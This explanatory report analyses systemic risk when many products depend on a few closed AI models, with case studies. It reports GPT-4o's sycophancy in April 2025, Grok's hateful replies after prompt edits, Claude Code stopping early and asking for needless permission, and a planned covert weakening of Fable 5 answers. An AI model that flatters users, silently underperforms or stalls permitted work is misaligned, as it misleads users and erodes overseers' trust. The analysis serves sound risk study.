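# Systemic risk from shared alignment failures in widely used AI models that outsiders cannot audit

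## Background: who depends on whom, and what can fail together

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code or commands to other software in answer to written instructions. Building one of the strongest models costs so much that only a few companies do it, and most other businesses rent access to one. A bank's complaints assistant and a shop's support chatbot may therefore run on the same model under different brand names. An alignment failure occurs when a model acts against the intentions of its developer, the business using it or the customer, although it was able to act as intended. A shared alignment failure occurs when the same failure appears in many products at once because they use the same model, or different models whose failures have a common cause. It carries systemic risk, the risk that many parts of a system fail together and cause more harm than they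 would by failing separately.

Most heavily used models are closed. The developer keeps the weights private. These are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Outsiders can use the model only through a finished product or an API, an interface that lets another company's software send it requests.

### From the developer to the customer

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether they can return a pair of shoes after six weeks. The shop is the deployer, meaning it built a product on a model that someone else trained. Its software puts the question after a system prompt, a fixed set of instructions that might include the shop's name, tone and refund policy, and sends both through the API. At the other end, a safety classifier may read the message first. This smaller model scores text for danger and can block it. Some services also route requests among several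 models, sending easy questions to a cheaper one. The model writes a reply, which a classifier may also check, and the shop displays the result.

The computers doing this work often belong to a cloud host rather than the developer. Amazon's cloud division sells Anthropic's model Claude to businesses through its Bedrock platform (Fortune, 2026), and Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). A deployer can therefore buy the same model from two hosts, which protects it if one host's machines go down. But both hosts run the same weights, so a second host doesn't protect the deployer from faults in the model's behaviour.

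A model's behaviour develops in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents. This gives it knowledge and skill but no consistent manner, so it will continue abusive text as readily as polite text. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant using examples and reward signals. Reward signals are scores for the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores may come from human raters, a second model that imitates raters, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, whether or not the developer meant to reward it, so a model learns to agree with people if its raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

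Each party can change and inspect only part of this.

| Party | What it can change | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, reward signals, weights, classifiers, routing | The whole model, including its internal activity |
| Cloud host | Machines, serving software, the versions on offer | Load, faults, and whatever its contracts allow |
| Deployer | Its system prompt, the documents and tools it supplies, its own checks, its choice of model | Inputs and outputs of its own product |
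| End user | The wording of a question | The replies on one screen |

The deployer is responsible to the customer but has fairly little control over the system. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a public-private working group listed limited transparency from outside providers among their recurring problems, and noted that the models inside one system can change independently of each other. A bank that tested its assistant in spring may be running different models by autumn.

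### An outage, an error and an alignment failure

The shop's chatbot can let the customer down in several ways that look alike in a complaints log.

An AI service may be down because a data centre has lost power or the host's software has crashed. This is an outage, as is a fault that leaves the service running but slow or garbled. Everyone notices these failures quickly, and a second supplier is an effective remedy.

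The chatbot may state that the shop accepts returns for 60 days when the policy allows 30, because it misread a badly formatted document. This is an ordinary error, like one a new employee might make, because the model was attempting the task it was given.

A chatbot may also agree with a customer who insists that six weeks is fine, even though its system prompt contains the correct 30-day rule. If the same chatbot gives the 30-day rule to anyone who asks neutrally, it was able to answer correctly but agreed to please the customer. Researchers call this kind of alignment failure sycophancy.

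The wrong answer could be identical in the last two cases, so a single transcript will often not show which of them occurred. Telling them apart requires varying the question and checking whether the answer follows the facts or the customer's mood. Complaints are also a poor way to detect flattery, because flattered customers are content at least until the refund is refused.

### How many depend on how few

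How far such a habit could spread depends on how many products are built on each model. No public register records this, and the available figures measure different things.

The developers' own totals are the largest. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and that 2.5 million businesses used its products, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). For an earlier total of one million business customers, OpenAI said it counted every organisation actively paying for business use, through staff accounts or the API. An office with a few chat subscriptions therefore counts the same as a software company whose whole product runs on the model, and the software company's customers are not counted. Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Fried reports from it that half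 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and that nearly 2,000 customers pay $1 million or more.

The best academic source on how widely each AI company's models are used covers finance. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on web questionnaires answered by 628 organisations (352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators) between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the 615 that answered the question about models, 69% used OpenAI's, 47% Google's and 32% Anthropic's, and respondents could name several. Among the financial firms, 63% had internal workflows built on an outside company's model.

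Participation in the survey was voluntary, the sample leans towards smaller institutions, and firms keen on AI were probably more likely to reply. "Use" also covers everything from a single trial to an entire complaints desk. In a contribution to the same report, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, report that five providers supplied over 80% of the models respondents used. The share in the published counts is lower but still high. The five most-named providers account for 1,162 of 1,697 mentions, or 68%, which rises to 77% if the "others" category is excluded.

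Official statistics are more limited. In the Bank of England's survey of firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three model providers accounted for 44% of all model providers named, and third parties supplied a third of AI uses. The survey is old for this field, and the Bank planned a new round for 2026. Dependence is still far from universal across a whole economy. In its business survey of April and May 2026, Statistics Canada found that 19.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous year, three times the share two years before.

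*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that the market in model use became less concentrated over three years, with its Herfindahl-Hirschman index falling from 4,558 to 2,086. The index is the sum of the squared market shares in percent, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The fall is equivalent to going from about two equal-sized competitors to about five. American merger guidelines still class a market at the lower score as highly concentrated. Large banks have also come to rely less on OpenAI, which supplied the model for roughly half of their disclosed AI uses in mid-2024 and about a third by the end of 2025, according to data from the research firm Evident in Banking Exchange's *Banks Reduce Reliance on OpenAI Models, Analysis Reveals*.

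Concentration looks different when measured by spending. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from applications to hundreds of different models. When weighted by dollars spent instead of text processed, concentration among model developers rose by 72%. Only 35.8% of the applications used two or more models, and the median application sent all of its text to a single model. OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so if most of its customers stay with one model, deployers with a direct contract probably do so at least as often. However, OpenRouter's many small applications may not behave like a bank's.

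Even in a market with five suppliers, most deployers can therefore depend on just one each. Products sold under different brands can also share underlying models. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI*, a July 2026 poll of US businesses, found that 55% of organisations had approved or were using Google's Gemini, 48% ChatGPT and 45% Microsoft's Copilot. But Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models and later added Anthropic's, so a firm with both ChatGPT and Copilot may depend on OpenAI for both.

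A fault introduced in a new version of a model does not affect deployers who still use an older one. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service? (2026)*, a study of models whose weights are public, found that demand was sharply concentrated on a few model families, but that older versions were still in use alongside newer ones. Where deployers of closed models can also stay on an older version, a new fault will miss some of them.

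The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that few financial regulators collect data on which AI suppliers the firms they supervise depend on, and that nearly half have no plans to start within two years.

### The idea of monoculture

The theory behind the worry predates the current market. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) called it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name compares this to farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a region that plants one crop. Computer security researchers had already used the same comparison for years.

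Kleinberg and Raghavan show that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without an outside shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up on a list whose mistakes have already influenced the first pick. A separate ranking, even a somewhat less accurate one, would give the second firm a fresh assessment of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two mild conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by adopting whatever its rival does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither adopted it. The problem disappears when the algorithm is near-perfect.

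This theorem is about hiring and does not measure language models, but the same incentive applies to those who deploy them. Each deployer can be right to pick the best model available while the deployers as a group end up worse off, and no single deployer can fix that by choosing more carefully.

Rishi Bommasani and a large group of colleagues at Stanford University widened the idea in 2021. They introduced the term foundation model for a large model that others adapt to many tasks, and warned that everything built on such a model inherits its defects. A year later, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended monoculture from identical systems to similar ones that share components, such as training data or a foundation model. They also proposed a way to measure the result. Take the share of people whom every system fails, and divide it by the share one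 would expect if the systems failed independently:

H = P(all k systems fail the same person) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ is the failure rate of the first system, f₂ that of the second, and so on. If two screening programs each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, and their errors are independent, 1% of applicants will be wrongly rejected by both. If the actual share is 5%, H is 5.

Their experiments supported part of the hypothesis. Sharing training data reliably raised H. Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results, which surprised the researchers, and much depended on how the user adapted the model. Training only a thin layer on top of a frozen model consistently made outcomes more alike than retraining the model itself. A deployer of a closed model often changes only the system prompt, not the weights. That seems closer to the frozen case, but the models in these experiments, CLIP and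 RoBERTa, were small by present standards, so applying the results to today's assistants is a guess.

Raghavan has since argued that critics took the farming analogy too far. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that when the number of jobs is fixed, employers using one algorithm instead of many changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when every outcome comes from one ranking.

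The first point is strong for hiring, where the number of places is fixed, but it does not apply to alignment failures. A chatbot that flatters customers in one shop does not make another shop's chatbot franker, so the total number of failures can grow with every product that uses the model. The second point, that one correction could reach every product, does apply to alignment failures and is the best argument for relying on few models. But someone has to find the fault first, and when the model is closed, the people best placed to look for it work for the developer.

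### Two meanings of systemic risk

In finance, systemic risk means that trouble in part of the financial system disrupts the services the rest of the economy needs. Analysts study the system as a whole because a crisis can build up from institutions that each looked sound. British regulators have begun to apply this approach to AI. A review for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, warned that firms could come to depend on a small number of technology companies for critical operations (reported in Insurance Journal, 2026). The Bank of England working group distinguished between a provider's outage, whose effects can spread visibly within minutes, and correlated errors, which can spread gradually from firm to firm and may only become apparent when somebody compares firms. A shared alignment failure would usually be of the slow kind, since each deployer sees only its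 own chatbot.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines systemic risk differently, as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its possible harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of businesses using the model. The law presumes that a model falls in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it.

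Both senses of systemic risk include reach, so they overlap for the largest models. But under the Act, regulators assess each model separately, by how capable and how widespread it is. A financial supervisor would regard a flaw shared by several mid-sized models from different developers as a systemic risk, even if none of them exceeded the Act's threshold. The Act's definition has no obvious place for such a flaw.

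## How one developer's decision changes many products

A deployer's product can start behaving differently even when the deployer has changed nothing. The developer may have retrained the model, edited an instruction, tightened a safety classifier or moved requests to different machines. The number of other products that change at the same time depends on which of these the developer did.

### Where a change can enter

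Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the changes that developers make after release into three layers.

At the model layer, the developer can alter the weights through more post-training, distillation (training one model to imitate another), or quantization (storing the weights as less precise numbers so that the model costs less to run). Every product that uses the resulting version inherits any habit in its weights. A deployer can try to weaken the habit with a system prompt but cannot remove it.

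At the system layer, the developer leaves the weights unchanged and alters what surrounds them: the system prompt, the classifiers, the routing of requests among models, the documents and tools the model can use, or how much reasoning the model does before it replies (its reasoning effort). These changes are quick to make and can drastically alter a model's behavior, as xAI found with its chatbot Grok in 2025.

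The surface layer is how a person or program reaches the model. A developer's own chatbot and its API may run different versions, with different system prompts and classifiers. A fault in the chatbot may therefore be missing from the API, so a regulator who tests only one cannot be sure about the other.

How many products a developer's decision affects depends largely on which part of the system it changes. A system prompt that a developer writes for its own chatbot normally affects only that chatbot, because companies that use the model through the API write their own. A change to the classifiers or serving software can affect all of the model's users, and a change to the weights affects every product built on that version of the model.

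Abraham and Bucknall call a change a silent update if it materially alters what users receive and the developer does not publicly tie it to a named version and a date. An unannounced change to a classifier qualifies, even if the model's weights stay the same.

### Aliases and snapshots

Every request that a shop's software sends through an API includes the name of a model. Some names are snapshot identifiers, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07, which each refer to one fixed version. Others are aliases, such as gpt-5, which the model's developer can point to a newer version at any time.

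Suppose the shop's programmer wrote an alias into the chatbot's code in January, and in March the developer points that alias to a new version of the model. The chatbot still sends the same request, but a different model answers it. Nobody at the shop chose this change or will know about it unless someone reads the developer's release notes. Every other deployer that uses the alias moves to the new version at about the same time.

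Developers openly state that the model behind an alias can change. Abraham and Bucknall quote a statement in Anthropic's documentation that aliases "update over time", and a similar statement from Google. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat since May 2024, and its release notes recorded ten releases under that name over nineteen months. Groq, which hosts other developers' models, automatically redirects requests for some older models to newer ones. But only two of the nine developers in the study published a list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to.

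Aliases let deployers receive improvements without doing any work. If a developer finds that its model flatters customers and trains it to stop, an alias delivers the fix to thousands of products at once. An update that introduced the flattery would have reached those products just as quickly.

A deployer that names a snapshot instead keeps the same weights when the developer releases a new version. If the new version flatters customers, this deployer's product keeps its old behaviour, and the deployer can test the new version before switching to it.

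The protection ends when the developer retires the snapshot. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock platform listed it until 10 September. A retirement date makes all remaining deployers move to a newer model within a short period, including those who had deliberately kept the old one.

The developer or host can also change the classifiers, routing and serving software around a snapshot while its name stays the same. Microsoft's Azure platform applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 snapshot can behave differently depending on which service a deployer uses. The API's reply includes a model name, but Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets outsiders, including deployers, confirm that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind the name are the ones the developer tested.

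### A new reward signal: GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented case of a single update spreading an alignment failure to a very large number of people involved GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI described the episode a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, its staff tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them in a single model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

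When a developer trains a model on several reward signals, what the model learns depends on how much weight each one has. Some invented numbers show how an extra signal can reverse the outcome. Say the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the frank answer wins:

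frank: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77
flattering: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63

If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins:

frank: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68
flattering: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

Both signals still score each answer as they did before. OpenAI believes something similar happened when its combined changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery went away.

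OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which a small group of users received the new version and OpenAI compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns with those of other users. Such A/B tests can hardly reveal that a model has learned to please people, because people give good ratings to a model that pleases them.

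Some expert testers on OpenAI's staff, who talk to each new model before launch, reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discourages it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Managers therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few people's unease, and they chose to launch, which OpenAI later described as the wrong decision.

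The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected a subtle update and did not announce it. According to the company, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday staff could see that the behaviour was wrong, and late that night they edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

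The Sunday fix made the model noticeably franker with a few lines of instruction and no change to its weights, so the model could already have answered more frankly. Since the Model Spec also discouraged flattery, the flattery was an alignment failure rather than a lack of skill.

The episode lasted about five days, from first release to completed rollback. It ended quickly because the flattery was crude enough that users complained within a weekend. Milder flattery would have passed the same tests and might have stayed in place much longer.

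### A few lines of prompt: Grok in May and July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on Musk's social network X. Twice in 2025, new instructions changed Grok's behavior overnight.

In the early hours of 14 May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated things, such as how often the streaming service HBO had changed its name or what a baseball player had earned. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports xAI's explanation that someone had altered the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor for incidents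 around the clock. It had already blamed an employee's unapproved change in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation.

The second incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI updated code that fed into the Grok bot and the update brought discarded instructions back into use. Over the following day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without prompting. The change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

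To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changed. They settled on three instructions: that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. None of these mentions Jews or Hitler, and a reviewer could easily have approved them. But a bot that mirrors the tone of a hateful thread produces more hate, and xAI concluded that the instructions had led Grok to prioritise matching earlier posts over responding responsibly.

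By xAI's account, the July incident was an alignment failure, since a few lines that engineers could simply remove made the bot depart from its intended behaviour. The May incident is harder to classify. Grok roughly followed its prompt, but the person who wrote that prompt had no authority to do so, and neither the company nor the users had asked for the result. Better training would probably not have prevented it, because a model that follows its system prompt will also follow an intruder's edits to it. For a developer with many customers, control over who may edit the system prompt is therefore a safety matter.

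Both of xAI's explanations are about the bot on X. Neither is evidence that companies using Grok through the API, with their own prompts, saw the same behaviour.

### Worse work without misconduct: Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code is a tool that lets Anthropic's model read, write and run code in a programmer's own files. For much of March and April 2026, users complained that it had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced these complaints to three separate changes.

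| Change to Claude Code | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Faulty code for clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April |
| System prompt instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because, on the high setting, the model occasionally took so long that the screen seemed frozen. Its tests had shown that the medium setting made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. The tests were accurate in this case, but Anthropic wrongly judged that programmers would prefer speed to intelligence.

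The March fault came from a change meant to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. When a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it keep deleting at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept editing files with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' usage limits faster, because each shortened request no longer matched the stored copy that makes repeat requests cheap.

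This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and the staff's own use of the tool. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, a condition that tests rarely include. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the tool displayed its reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

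The April instruction limited the model to 25 words between steps and 100 words in a final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the prompt one at a time. One test showed a 3% drop in performance for two versions of the model, and the company withdrew the instruction at once.

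Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March and resolved the last of the three problems almost seven weeks after making the first change. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like the usual ones. Anthropic said that neither its staff's usage nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first.

This was a loss of quality, not an alignment failure. A programmer who has less time to think and keeps losing their notes will do worse work even while trying to do it well. But the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, which found that Claude had begun to stop too early, avoid responsibility and ask for permission it did not need. The same behaviour in a colleague would be called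 shirking, but Laurenzo linked it to a reduction in the model's thinking. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis was probably misreading at least part of the data, because Anthropic had stopped showing users the full reasoning.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic had told people about the change. Cherny said that a pop-up in the tool had announced the lower effort setting, and a spokesperson pointed to the public list of changes, but many users said the company had not made the change prominent. An on-screen notice reaches the programmers who rely on the tool, but not their employers' customers.

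Anthropic made all three changes to its own products, not to the API, so a business that had built its own coding tool on the same models would have noticed nothing.

### A fixed name and a worse answer: the faults of August 2025

Deployers using the API fared worse in the summer of 2025. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, recalled Anthropic's earlier assurances that it does not change a model's weights after release without changing the version number. That summer's faults were in the systems that run the weights, so the assurances did not protect deployers from them.

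Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that the company found. The first began on 5 August and sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests for that model until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its machines made it far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Once a customer's request had gone to the wrong server, the next few were likely to go there too, so the fault affected some customers repeatedly and others not at all.

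The second fault began on 25 August and corrupted the output. Some people who asked questions in English received replies with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some received code with obvious mistakes. The third fault was in the step where the model chooses its next word. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most probable candidates, but a bug in the software that translates the method into chip instructions made it return the wrong ones under certain conditions. An older workaround had hidden this bug until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had solved the underlying problem.

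Customers had been reporting poor answers since early August. Anthropic opened an investigation late that month and fixed or reversed most of the faults between 2 and 12 September. Its evaluations had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules protected customers by limiting which conversations engineers could read, but this also slowed the search for the cause.

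These failures should be classed with outages, because the fault was in the service and not in the model's dispositions. A deployer able to switch hosts, which is the remedy for an outage, would have avoided nearly all of the trouble. The routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and affected less than 0.0004% on Google's platform, and the corrupted output did not occur on either.

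The episode is still relevant to alignment failures because it shows that a developer's change can reach API customers who have pinned a model version, and that the developer may take weeks to notice the problem. Anthropic's engineers were looking for broken output, which is easier to recognise than a model that has become a little too agreeable.

### Safeguards that change under one name

A developer can also deliberately change many products at once through classifiers and routing. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it placed classifiers in front of the model to detect requests about cybersecurity or about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a rival model. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests instead, and Anthropic told users when this happened. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

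Anthropic had planned for Fable 5 to still answer requests about building advanced AI models, but less well and without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the methods from Anthropic's safety document: altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity directly, or adding a small set of extra trained weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of its traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected within hours of the launch, and that the company soon apologised and made the safeguard visible.

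Anthropic intended this behaviour, so for the developer it was not a failure. But a customer given a deliberately weakened answer as if it were the model's best would have been in the same position as the customer of a model that held back without its developer intending it. The public learned of the plan because Anthropic disclosed it in a 319-page document. A developer that had not disclosed such a safeguard could have run it for much longer, and at 0.03% of traffic hardly anyone would have seen enough examples to notice a pattern.

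The visible safeguards kept changing too. On 1 July, Fable 5 returned from a suspension with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocked a reported way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless coding requests than before. In August the company updated the biology classifier, first on its own platforms and later on cloud hosts' platforms. So a deployer that requested claude-fable-5 in June, July and August got different treatment for the same request, even if the weights never changed.

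Anthropic's own apps switch to a weaker model automatically when a request is blocked, but API customers have to set up the switch themselves, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Until they do, a blocked request returns the usual success code with a note that the model stopped. If a deployer's software checks only for error codes, it may treat the response as a finished answer and show the customer a blank space.

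### The developer's control as a supply risk

In September 2026 a US federal appeals court upheld a government decision that treated a developer's control over its model as a security risk. Anthropic's contract terms did not allow the military to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War wanted the right to any lawful use, which Anthropic refused in late February. On 3 March Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) that government lawyers argued the military could not rely on a company that might "pull the plug" at any time because of its views.

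The judges held, by two votes to one, that the department "had ample support" for seeing a national-security risk in Claude's continued use, according to the opinion as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The case depended on how to read a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk through acts such as sabotaging or otherwise manipulating a system. Anthropic argued that such acts imply bad intent. The majority disagreed and held that what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

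Judge Henderson, dissenting, wrote that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce limits in its contract that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, shares this objection, though its members have an obvious interest in the outcome. In August, a federal court in California had ruled against the government in a parallel case under a different law, finding that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. The September ruling may not stand. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought it likely that the full appeals court would rehear the case.

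The dispute was about permitted uses, so it is not evidence that Claude misbehaved. But the majority's reasoning also applies to the shop's chatbot. If the developer's motives are irrelevant, a deployer faces the same risk whether the developer changes the model out of principle, to save money or by mistake. The Pentagon responded by ordering the product removed from its systems within six months. A small business with one supplier and no spare engineers would find that much harder.

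### What deployers are known to have lost

No incident described so far is a documented case of an alignment failure spreading through an API into many companies' products. OpenAI made the GPT-4o update in ChatGPT and reported nothing about the API in its account. The Grok incidents took place on X. The Claude Code changes did not affect the API, and the faults that reached API customers were infrastructure faults rather than alignment failures. Retraining has accidentally produced an alignment failure, and a developer's change has reached deployers who had changed nothing themselves, but the public record does not yet contain both in one event.

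There is even less evidence of what businesses lost. The most specific complaints come from engineers at large companies. Laurenzo wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering, and Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, called it "extremely sloppy" even at the highest effort setting. Nolan gives no figure for delayed projects or lost money in either case. Both used Anthropic's tool directly, and their complaints do not show whether any flawed code reached their companies' customers. When Anthropic explained the faults of 2025, it counted requests but did not estimate what users lost because of the bad answers.

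The one sudden loss that hit all business customers was a loss of access. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Access began to return on 1 July. Every deployer knew within hours that something was wrong and could switch to another model, including Anthropic's other models, which stayed available.

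A deployer hit by a shared alignment failure might see only a few more refunds or odd conversations. Even if it traced them to a developer's update, it would have little reason to disclose that its product had misled customers. Developers can count requests but cannot see what happened to the deployer's customers afterwards. The lack of recorded losses is therefore only weak evidence that the losses were small. It doesn't support large estimates either, and anyone who offers one is extrapolating from what happened to direct users.

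## What correlation does to the total harm

Even without recorded losses, probability theory shows that when deployers share a model, the average number of failures stays the same, but months in which a large fraction of them fail together become much more likely.

### The same average, a much wider spread

Suppose N deployers each have probability p of a serious failure in a given month. Let Xᵢ be 1 if deployer i fails that month and 0 otherwise. The number of failures is S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N. Its average is Np, whether or not the failures are related.

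The correlation between two deployers' failures, written ρ (rho), compares how often both fail with how often both would fail by coincidence:

ρ = [P(both fail) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the two deployers always fail in the same months. Assume that every pair has the same ρ. The variance of S, which measures how far it strays from its average, then has two parts. Each deployer contributes its own variance, p(1 − p). Each ordered pair of different deployers contributes a covariance of ρp(1 − p), and there are N(N − 1) such pairs. The total is

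Var(S) = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, is the square root of this variance. Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori give the same formula in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* and mention uses for such models, including birth defects in animal litters, failing storage computers and loan defaults.

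If 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance of serious failure in a month, the expected number of failures is 10, whether or not the failures are correlated. The standard deviation is about 3 if the failures are independent, about 55 if the correlation ρ between any two deployers' failures is 0.3, and about 100 if the deployers all fail together or not at all. Even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation, to about 10, because each of the almost one million ordered pairs of deployers adds a little to the variance.

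With a correlation of 0.3, if one deployer fails this month, the chance that another one fails too rises from 1% to about 31%.

The number of failures cannot fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 55 around an average of 10 must come from many quiet months and a few terrible ones. But ρ does not determine how terrible they are. These invented patterns all have an average of 10 failures a month:

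| Pattern | Most months | Bad months | Frequency of bad months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | About 10 failures | Rarely above 20 | – |
| ρ = 0.3, rare total failure | About 7 failures | All 1,000 fail | Once in 28 years |
| ρ = 0.3, partial failure | No failures | About 307 fail | Once in 31 months |
| ρ = 1 | No failures | All 1,000 fail | Once in 100 months |

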